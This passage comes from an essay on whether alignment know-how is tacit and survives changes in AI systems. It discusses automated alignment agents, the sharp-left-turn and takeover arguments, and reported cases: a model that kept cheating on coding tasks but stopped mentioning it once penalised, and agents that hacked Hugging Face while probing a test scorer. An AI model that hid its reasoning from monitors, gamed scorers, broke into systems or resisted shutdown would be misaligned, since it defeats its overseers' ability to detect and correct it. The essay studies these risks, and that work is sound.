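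There were ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

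improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results for three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

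Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues add that people at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. Two of the three authors work in Anthropic's research programmes and were testing an Anthropic model, so an outside replication would be useful.

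The comparison also leaves out most of what tacit knowledge could contribute, because each human could submit only a written proposal. If experienced researchers are better mainly at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and deciding what to try next, they had no chance to show it. The same limitation affects the finding that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, since the agents worked without the person who had the idea.

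Still, the agents didn't need an apprenticeship for this kind of work and relied mostly on the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the improvement fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they tried this only once.

In a further test, a weaker Claude model wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the released model. Chen and colleagues contrast this small number of examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to fix,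 so it can't show that the rest of a company's alignment work is unnecessary.

### Agents without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. They gave an agent the research question from each of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 to run the model and further money for experiments. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

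The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

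The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the test cases looked hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered the whole approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the problem was prioritization. The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

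So the agents had the criticisms in writing but lacked a sense of which ones mattered. The F-1's builders needed the same sense to judge a stray drill mark, but they could check their judgement by firing the engine, whereas an agent with an open-ended question has no such test.

The sample is only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to compare it with. A second run of one project, using an OpenAI model and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

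The two studies are compatible, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score that somebody else had designed. People had already decided what counts as sycophancy, built tests for it and checked that the tests worked. Much of the judgement was therefore in the benchmark before the agents started, which is a form of black-boxing. Where nobody can build such a test, bad work may go unnoticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important alignment tasks are of this kind, so automated research could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains serious errors neither people nor agents detect.

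### Relational, somatic or collective

Most of the know-how in these studies is relational, meaning that someone could write it down. How to score an unfinished summary, for example, was eventually written down. Much of the rest stays unwritten for commercial reasons, since the companies with the most capable models compete and don't publish complete recipes. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks, but didn't mention this in the 81-page report that accompanied the model. Outsiders can't tell from such omissions whether a company has deep skill or only a few tricks.

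Little of the know-how seems to be somatic. Code and weights can be copied exactly, and no step requires a steady hand. The best candidate is an experienced engineer's ability to spot a training run that is about to fail. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to machine-learning papers, and uses "somatic" for what an agent learns by running a program and reading its error messages and results. This is a much looser use of the word than Collins's, because error messages are text that anyone can save and pass on.

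Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth months of work and which results to believe, may be collective. Researchers find it hard to define. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't agree among themselves whether the agents in their study had lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion. Taste also seems hard to teach. Starace and colleagues say they struggled to train other people to write PaperBench's requirements to the standard they wanted, although the finished product is a checklist. Each checklist took several weeks of work with an author of the paper it covered.

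These accounts fit the idea that people pick up standards by working alongside others who have them, but they don't establish it. There is also evidence that the standards are less widely shared than the word "collective" implies. On two occasions NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Hurried reviewing explains part of the disagreement, but Stephen Turner, who doubted that a group's members share a practice, would expect some disagreement even among careful reviewers.

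Taste might also be learnable from examples. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that Inherent Laboratories trained to have "an intuition" for research problems with missing details. Faraday directs a much larger coding model, and the company reports that the pair do better than the larger model alone. If so, at least some of this judgement doesn't require years in a research group.

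Nobody has measured what share of alignment practice is tacit. Li and colleagues come closest to a definition that would allow it. They start from all the decisions that somebody has to make to reproduce a paper, and count a decision as tacit if the paper doesn't settle it but other resources do, such as code from related papers or the results of running the program. The share would then be

tacit share = decisions settled only by the other resources ÷ all decisions

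This depends on who is reading, because an expert can settle more from the same page than a beginner. It also leaves out anything that no available resource would settle, which is where the deepest tacit knowledge would be. Their own test measured performance instead, and on 40 recent papers their system's programs came within about 10 per cent of the official versions on average. This suggests that an agent can recover much of what such papers omit, without talking to the authors.

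Researchers could use PaperBench for a more direct measurement by giving half the agents the authors' addenda and the other half only the papers. The difference in scores would show how much the clarifications in the addenda helped. Measuring taste would take a slower experiment, in which some newcomers work on an open question alone and others talk to an experienced researcher every week.

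## Whether hands-on skill survives a change in the kind of AI system

By the time Huang and colleagues published the know-how they had recovered from OpenAI's summarizer, DPO had already made some of it less useful. Some researchers expect much of what they learn from today's AI systems to carry over to far more capable ones. Others expect that knowledge to fail just when it matters most. The two groups disagree partly because they have different changes to AI systems in mind.

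### What a change can break

A change in the system matters to a skilled person only if it removes something the skill depends on. This can happen in three ways.

- The object changes. Developers adopt a new architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) or a new training method. Knowledge tied to the old design becomes useless, like the rule for scoring unfinished summaries. Broader skills, such as running a fair comparison between two models, should survive.
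- The feedback disappears. Developers can no longer see their errors, or can't afford to make any. Weapons designers lost much of their feedback when simulation replaced nuclear tests. People who learned by trial and error can carry on as before, but they can't find out whether their methods still work.
- The system begins to respond to being tested. A sapphire crystal doesn't ring for longer because somebody is measuring it, but an AI system that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Skill in designing and interpreting tests then becomes unreliable, and so does any other skill that people have checked only by testing.

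Feedback can disappear even if the architecture stays the same. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that current techniques rely on human supervision, which people won't be able to provide reliably for systems that surpass them. Taylor (2016) rejected long-term solutions that depend on a system's ignorance of a fact it could discover or its inability to think of a strategy. A test fails this standard if it works only because the model doesn't recognize it as a test.

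### The case that skill carries over

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by scaling up existing learning methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and put its chance at more than 10 per cent. He also thought that most of the unknown details, such as the exact architecture, mattered little for alignment, so researchers could work on the problem almost as well before such systems existed.

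He supported this with a simple bound. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the likeliest possibility has probability p. Researchers who bet on that possibility will be right with probability p, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up their work by at most a factor of

1/p

If p is 0.25, they would work at most four times as fast.

The bound assumes that researchers can already do the work for the most likely case. That may be true of ideas but is seldom true of a craft. Pendray could not have learned to forge wootz before he had any ingots. Christiano himself wrote that nobody yet knew how to turn the alignment proposals of the time into code. His argument is a good reason to start research early but a weaker one to expect hands-on skill to last.

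His forecast has held up well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls the old post a good description of 2026, and expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. If he is right, changes in the kind of AI system should damage hands-on skills less than they have so far.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made a more empirical case in 2022. He accepted that larger networks can suddenly gain new abilities, which makes trends a poor guide, but argued that many findings still hold after these jumps. His clearest illustration is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network err. Researchers discovered these in 2013. As far as Steinhardt knew, every later kind of network had the same weakness and the same main partial remedy, which was to train the network on such inputs.

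Another example is the amount of data a network needs. From about 2016, papers showed that a network already trained on other data could learn a new task from fewer examples. Language models later needed far fewer still. Steinhardt also expected networks to keep behaving sensibly in situations their training had not settled. He rated them about 8 on a scale from 0 (random) to 10 (exactly as intended), but called this a prediction rather than a finding.

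He compared such research to the work of the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that attack bacteria. Sceptics thought these viruses were too simple to teach much about complex organisms, but the group's discoveries helped found molecular biology. One reader replied that the group knew what to look for because it already knew a great deal about humans. Aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

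Steinhardt chose findings that had lasted and did not count those that hadn't, so his list can't show how often findings survive. His examples are also explicit knowledge, and the descriptions of problems have lasted best. The same is true of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* includes reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and developers of AI agents still struggle with it. A newcomer can learn much more from the paper about which problems to worry about than about what to do.

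### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expects a "sharp left turn", a change that would break most alignment methods at once. His argument has four premises.

1. Some AI system will generalize so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering.
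2. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training tends to push systems towards general ability.
3. Nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted.
4. A capable system has reasons to avoid shutdown whatever its goals are, and these reasons work against the restraints that developers have trained into it.

Soares concludes that a system's abilities will generalize further than its alignment. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did so through hunger and sexual desire, before anyone could understand reproductive success as an aim. When people became clever enough to understand it, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

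He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly. Its staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the system still thinks accurately, as trained, but no longer accepts shutdown. All the staff's experience comes from systems that could not yet do anything very dangerous.

Critics have concentrated on the analogy between evolution and AI development. One commenter on the post pointed out that any solution will exploit some difference between the two, so the analogy alone can't be used to tell a good plan from a bad one. Another reader, commenting on Soares's later post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, objected that evolution produces the machinery of learning and does not train the mind itself. Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer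 Yudkowsky"*, considers raising a child a closer comparison.

These replies weaken the analogy more than the argument. Steinhardt challenges the argument directly by denying the third premise. He thinks a capable network will generalize in one of a fairly small number of natural ways, and that "do what humans actually want" is one of them. If so, developers may need only a little more information to select it. He admits that they can't get this information just by rewarding good answers, since a deceptive system would give the same answers. He hopes better interpretability tools will provide it.

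Little that has happened since 2022 can settle this. Language models have become much better at following instructions and answering moral questions, but Soares said in advance that he would not count such improvements as evidence against his view. He conceded that sceptics may see nothing to change their minds until it is too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that he might also reconsider if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he didn't say which levels, so nobody can check whether systems have already passed them.

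### Alchemy, and the last test

According to the *IABIED Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Chapter 11 is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (online *Resources for Chapter 11*). Soares had already complained in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI engineers build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. One of his defenders compared machine learning to "ancient culinary arts and medicine".

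The wootz smiths had a craft of this kind, and it may have stopped working when their ore changed. However, people can sometimes adapt a craft to new materials without knowing why it works, as cooks did with new ingredients long before anyone understood the chemistry.

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If so, nearly all of the knowledge missing from alignment could be written down. On this view, alignment mostly lacks knowledge that nobody has yet, which no apprenticeship could supply.

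The book argues against relying on experience because developers can learn from their mistakes only while an AI system can't kill everyone or resist correction. A passage from its online resources, which a participant quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this period Before. In the period it calls After, the system could do both, so one mistake is fatal. Developers must therefore align the system Before and rely on that alignment After, in conditions they could never test.

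Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see whether he could safely rule a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour proves little. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports a similar comparison with space probes, which engineers can test only in an approximation of the conditions on Mars. Probes still crash, even though the engineers' methods are far more exact than those of AI developers.

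An alignment researcher in the discussion replied that there will be many Bobs. Developers will give each generation of AI systems slightly more responsibility, so any tendency to deceive should cause gradually larger failures well before a system could kill everyone. Developers would see no warning only if the systems hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other things.

Others answered that developers can fix every failure they see and still miss the one that appears only when a takeover would succeed. A system that wanted power would be foolish to reveal that early on. The researcher's reply is persuasive about systems that are not yet good at planning, and there may be many generations of these. It is less persuasive about the last step, because a system's situation changes when it could take over. The two sides mostly disagree about how much developers would learn about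 that step from the earlier failures.

### Methods that could fail together

Christiano now takes a position between these, guessing that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He divides most current research into work on how models generalize, work on preventing harmful behaviour, and work on detecting misalignment. The methods for influencing how models generalize could all fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details. The methods for preventing harm could also fail together once people can't recognize malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.

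*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same difficulty. Every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, so researchers increasingly combine several. If three safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. That rises to one time in ten if they always fail from the same cause. A change in the kind of AI system could be such a cause, because it could make the skills behind all three safeguards obsolete at once.

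Christiano also doubts that people will learn how to replace methods by watching them fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Christiano thinks a model that tried to take over a government could be doing much the same thing with more ability. If so, the smaller failure would warn developers without necessarily showing them how to prevent the larger one.

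### Preference training: from robots to agents

Developers have kept much of preference training through smaller changes in the kind of AI system. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a reward model on their choices. OpenAI used essentially the same formula for its reward model when it began training language models with this method.

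Researchers took longer to relearn how to collect good comparisons. In a 2019 project, OpenAI's summarizing models learned mainly to copy sentences from the source text, because the people judging the summaries tended to reward copying. For the 2020 summarizer, the researchers changed how they collected judgements and worked more closely with the judges. It therefore took about three years to get from simulated robots to a summarizer whose summaries people often preferred to those written by humans.

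Training changed again from late 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers trained them largely on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in its January 2025 report on R1 that it had avoided learned reward models in the main reasoning training because a model might exploit them, though it used them later to make R1 helpful and harmless. Developers kept preference comparisons for qualities that no program can check, but they had to learn how models exploit the checking programs.

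They have not finished learning this. Nearly two years after the first reasoning models, Christiano writes that modern systems "are not aligned with human intent" and that penalizing bad behaviour may only teach them to avoid the penalty. An engineer who had caught the summarizer exploiting its reward model would recognize the problem at once, but would need new ways to catch an agent doing the same thing over several hours of work.

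### Interpretability: from images to language

Interpretability researchers had to replace more of their tools. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues studied a network that classifies images, often one neuron (a single unit of the network) at a time. They found neurons that detected curves or wheels by generating pictures that made a neuron respond strongly. They also traced how the network combined its window and wheel detectors to recognize a car.

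Generating such pictures helped little with text. Many neurons in language models also respond to several unrelated things, as the researchers had already found with some image neurons. In October 2023 a team at Anthropic that included Olah used a second network to separate the activity of a very small language model into patterns that mostly had one meaning each. By 2025 Lindsey and colleagues could partly trace calculations in a much larger model.

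It took more than three years to find comparable units in a tiny language model and about five to trace how a large one combined them. The researchers still aimed to break a network into meaningful parts and follow the connections, and they still checked explanations by altering the network. Olah worked on both kinds of network, so he may have carried some of this over. But Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working separately, published similar results on language models a few weeks before Anthropic did. Other people could get similar results without joining the original team, much as British and French groups nearly matched the inventors of the TEA laser.

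### Reading a model's written reasoning

Researchers need little special equipment to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but they soon learned to distrust that reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

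Written reasoning became more useful once developers trained models to rely on it for hard problems. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during training, and caught the second model planning to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized such plans heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers could write down the lesson in a sentence: developers who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence shouldn't train the model to make it look good.

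In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less informative with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A more capable system may do more of its work without writing it down, much as an experienced cyclist no longer thinks through each movement. The model need not be hiding anything, but the effect on a reader is similar. Reading this reasoning had been useful for monitoring reasoning models for only about two years, and it is too early to know how long developers will need to adapt or replace the practice.

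### Failures that developers could still see

In all three practices, developers could see that something had gone wrong and try again. They read the copied summaries, found neurons that made no sense, and noticed when written reasoning became less informative. These cases are therefore mostly evidence about changes in what developers were working on. Baker's experiment adds a little evidence about systems that respond to monitoring, though the researchers could still compare what the model wrote with what it did.

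The Hugging Face attack shows that developers are not always the first to see a failure. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The delay was short and OpenAI could still correct its systems, so developers could learn from this failure too.

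No AI developer has yet had to rely on a skill when mistakes could no longer be corrected. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* warns that success with today's products, where researchers can run an experiment and observe the result, may create a false sense of security. A longer run of such successes would make Steinhardt's view more plausible for the next ordinary change, but would provide little evidence about the situation Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

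There are safer tests of whether developers have mastered the easier cases. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review* asked for either almost no failures on the safety tests that current models can pass, or a complete human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Another warned that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero will treat any reduction as progress. That danger is greatest if a model can recognize the tests, since the failure rate may then fall without the model behaving any better elsewhere. A complete explanation of GPT-2 Small would avoid this problem, because the model is too simple to detect that it is being studied.

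## Whether theory can carry know-how

Even a complete explanation of GPT-2 Small would cover only one old model, and engineers would still have to find out how much of it applied to the next. Researchers in agent foundations study what idealized agents are and how they reason, hoping to find a theory that covers AI systems in general. If they find one, people could write it down and later apply it to systems that nobody has built yet.

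### The argument for theory

The case for relying on theory has four steps.

1. People who align today's AI systems learn much of their craft from those systems and from one another, so the craft may be lost if the systems change or the people leave.
2. Theorists can write a theory down, and strangers can apply it to systems that the theorists never saw.
3. Alignment has to work in systems unlike today's, possibly in the hands of people who never met today's researchers.
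4. Theory should therefore carry the knowledge that alignment needs.

This is a reconstruction. Writers on agent foundations argue mainly for the part about new systems and say little about departing staff or unwritten skills.

Yudkowsky argues for that part in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. One character expects pilots to point the rocket at the Moon and steer. The other first wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. She thinks people who can't solve this simpler problem don't understand the harder one. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, describes a similar exercise for AI, which is to program a hypothetical computer to make as much diamond as possible. It argues that researchers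 who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that standard theory is incomplete because it treats an agent like somebody playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can't be damaged by it. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and that world is too big for it to model in full. They present such problems more as confusions to clear up than as forecasts of particular failures.

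John Wentworth makes a more general case in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. People usually solve a maze by trying paths and turning back at dead ends. But a person who notices a long chain of walls with only one opening has learned a fact about the maze that stays true even if the start and exit move. Suppose a walker faces ten two-way choices before the opening and ten after it, which makes 2²⁰ possible routes, or about a million. A walker who knows about the opening can solve the two halves separately, with at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 checks.

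Such knowledge takes a lot of effort to acquire, and repeated use makes that effort worthwhile. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a speaker called mr-hire mostly agrees with Wentworth but asks whether the effort is always worthwhile. It may not be for someone who has to cross one maze once.

Step 2 contains two separate claims: that a theory applies to new systems, and that strangers can learn it from text. Newton's mechanics supports the first, since engineers used it to plan flights to the Moon nearly three centuries later. Historians can test the second by looking at how theories have spread.

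### Feynman diagrams

Theoretical physics doesn't require manual skills such as greasing a thread or keeping cells alive, so if written theory spreads easily in any field, it should do so there. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser traced the spread of the diagrams that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 for calculating how electrons and light interact.

Each line and junction in a diagram stands for a factor in a formula. When two electrons exchange n photons (particles of light), the size of the diagram's contribution is roughly proportional to

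αⁿ

where α is about 1/137. A physicist can therefore draw the few simplest diagrams, add up their contributions and ignore the rest.

When Feynman first presented the diagrams, at a small meeting in Pennsylvania, few of the leading physicists there could follow him. In early 1949 Freeman Dyson, who had talked with Feynman at length, published explicit rules for using them. Anyone with access to a good library could then read how the diagrams worked. But Kaiser found that nearly all the early American users had learned through personal contact with Feynman, Dyson or people close to them. Many had met Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where young theorists spent a year or two before taking jobs elsewhere and teaching the diagrams to their own students.

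As Feynman diagrams spread, groups began to use them differently. Feynman saw them as pictures of particles moving through space and time, while Dyson saw them as an aid to calculation in quantum field theory. Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley later kept the diagrams but rejected the theory from which Dyson had derived the rules for using them.

Physicists also had to judge when the diagrams were worth using, which the rules did not specify. For the forces inside an atomic nucleus, the number corresponding to α was well above 1, so more complicated diagrams contributed more, and adding up the simplest ones gave no reliable answer. Many early users drew diagrams for these forces anyway, to help them keep track of the possibilities.

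Soviet theorists could read the journals, but the Cold War had cut most of their contact with American physicists, and they took up the diagrams several years later. Many leading Soviet theorists were also working on nuclear weapons at the time, which may have contributed to the delay. Physicists in Japan also had little contact with Americans just after the war, but they adopted the diagrams quickly. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's group in Tokyo had already developed an equivalent theory, so its members had much less to learn from the articles.

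Kaiser's evidence has the same weakness as Collins's evidence about lasers. A physicist with a knowledgeable colleague down the corridor will naturally ask the colleague, but this doesn't prove that the article would not have been enough. The Japanese case suggests that text can convey a theory to readers who are nearly ready for it. Textbooks with worked problems later prepared many more readers, so physicists relied on contact early on partly because the technique was new.

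### The abc dispute

Even in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to contain everything a qualified reader needs, mathematicians still disagree about a proof that Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University published online in 2012.

Mochizuki claims to have proved the abc conjecture, which is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c, each counted once, and let

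q = ln c / ln r

For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 and q is 0.57. For 3 + 125 = 128, r is only 30 and q is 1.43. According to the conjecture, for any number greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a q above it.

The proof is about 600 pages long and uses Mochizuki's own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the idea. Take two copies of the whole numbers and match each number x in one copy with xᴺ in the other. This preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. It also multiplies the "height" of a number, meaning its logarithm, by N. Mochizuki says that an algorithm using only what the two copies share can put them on a common scale, and that their heights then agree up to a small error. If the height is h and the error is at most C, then

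Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1)

A bound of this kind on the heights leads to the abc conjecture.

Mathematicians held workshops on the theory in 2015 and 2016. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reports that Mochizuki refused to attend and did little to clarify his work. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two prominent German mathematicians, spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where Mochizuki compares the copies. They argued that no useful bound follows once one keeps track of how the copies correspond. Mochizuki replied that they had created the problem by oversimplifying his theory.

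Mochizuki is editor-in-chief of the journal that accepted the papers in 2020, and its other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. Scholze said his view was "unchanged", according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*. Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, finds a gap in Mochizuki's argument but offers his own theory, which is meant to include IUT as a special case.

A team led by Fumiharu Kato has tried to settle the dispute with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) describes the project, which began in earnest in September 2024. Two of its members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had already led an effort to formalize a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, had the job of explaining IUT to the others. They met for "bootcamps"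 in several countries and spent more than a year in intensive discussion.

By March 2026 the team could state the obstacle precisely enough to formalize it, but could not overcome it. Hoshi said many members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. The team did not know whether the proof had a gap or whether it had not fully understood the argument. Another member, Kiran Kedlaya, thinks the inconsistency Scholze and Stix reported came from a miscommunication, and considers the status of IUT unresolved. On 17 July the project released an interim report covering its evaluation, the remaining issues and how they relate to Scholze and Stix's objection (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026).

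Mochizuki's group is writing Lean code too. In April 2026 he described it as the early, "skeletal" part of the first of five stages. He says the code records the logic of the last part of the proof, but it was not yet ready for public release. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still considers the conjecture open and IUT flawed.

If Mochizuki is right, this is an extreme case of a theory that readers could not learn from text; otherwise, there was no proof to learn. Missing tacit knowledge is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2018, because Hoshi, an expert, worked in person for more than a year with capable people who wanted to understand. The Glasgow physicists needed only a few weeks with Checkhov. A gap in the proof now seems more likely, although the LANA team has not drawn that conclusion.

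### What a computer can check

Formal proof is the extreme case of explicit knowledge. A Lean proof leaves no step to the reader's judgement, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Human referees can't always be certain that a proof is correct. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recalls that twelve referees examined a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and, after four years, said they were 99 per cent sure of it.

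On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. The organizations that maintain Lean and its standard library, Mathlib, certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers, so mathematicians did not need to trust Alpöge or Claude. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

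Mathematicians can now build on the result without understanding the proof, much as the bakery could use its camera without knowing what makes a loaf good. But they still have to know what the computer has checked. Kevin Buzzard, who has long promoted Lean among mathematicians, illustrates this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, with a two-line Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

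In that case, an expert would notice the mistake at once. Other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. He also notes that OpenAI had released 290 results with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

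The Riemann hypothesis was easier because Mathlib already had a one-line definition that Alpöge had not written. A formally correct statement can also answer the wrong question. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, passed Lean's checks, but that mathematicians were debating whether it answered the original problem.

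Alignment has no definition as well established as the one in Mathlib. To prove that an AI system is aligned, somebody would first have to define alignment formally, and a proof based on a bad definition would still pass every check. Topaz says that only human mathematicians can judge whether the definitions are right. AI systems may come to help with that, but they would need a standard for a good definition, and people have trouble stating one.

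Formal text also requires prepared readers. Mochizuki values Lean more for communication than for verification, yet he concedes that how well his skeletal code works as communication depends on how much its readers already understand.

### Applying a theory

Even readers who fully understand a theorem have to recognize where it applies. Polanyi called the rules of an art "maxims", and held that applying them correctly is part of the art. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave an example from physics in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Students learn Newton's second law as f = ma, but for a falling body they have to write it as

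mg = m d²s/dt²

and for a simple pendulum as

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen, l the pendulum's length and θ its angle. Students often say that they understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. Kuhn thought they overcame this by learning to see a new problem as like one they had already solved. A further rule about when to use each version would not be enough, because students would also need to know how to apply that rule, as in Ryle's regress.

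A determined student can practise without a master, because textbooks have problems with answers at the back. But the student needs those answers, or some other way to discover mistakes.

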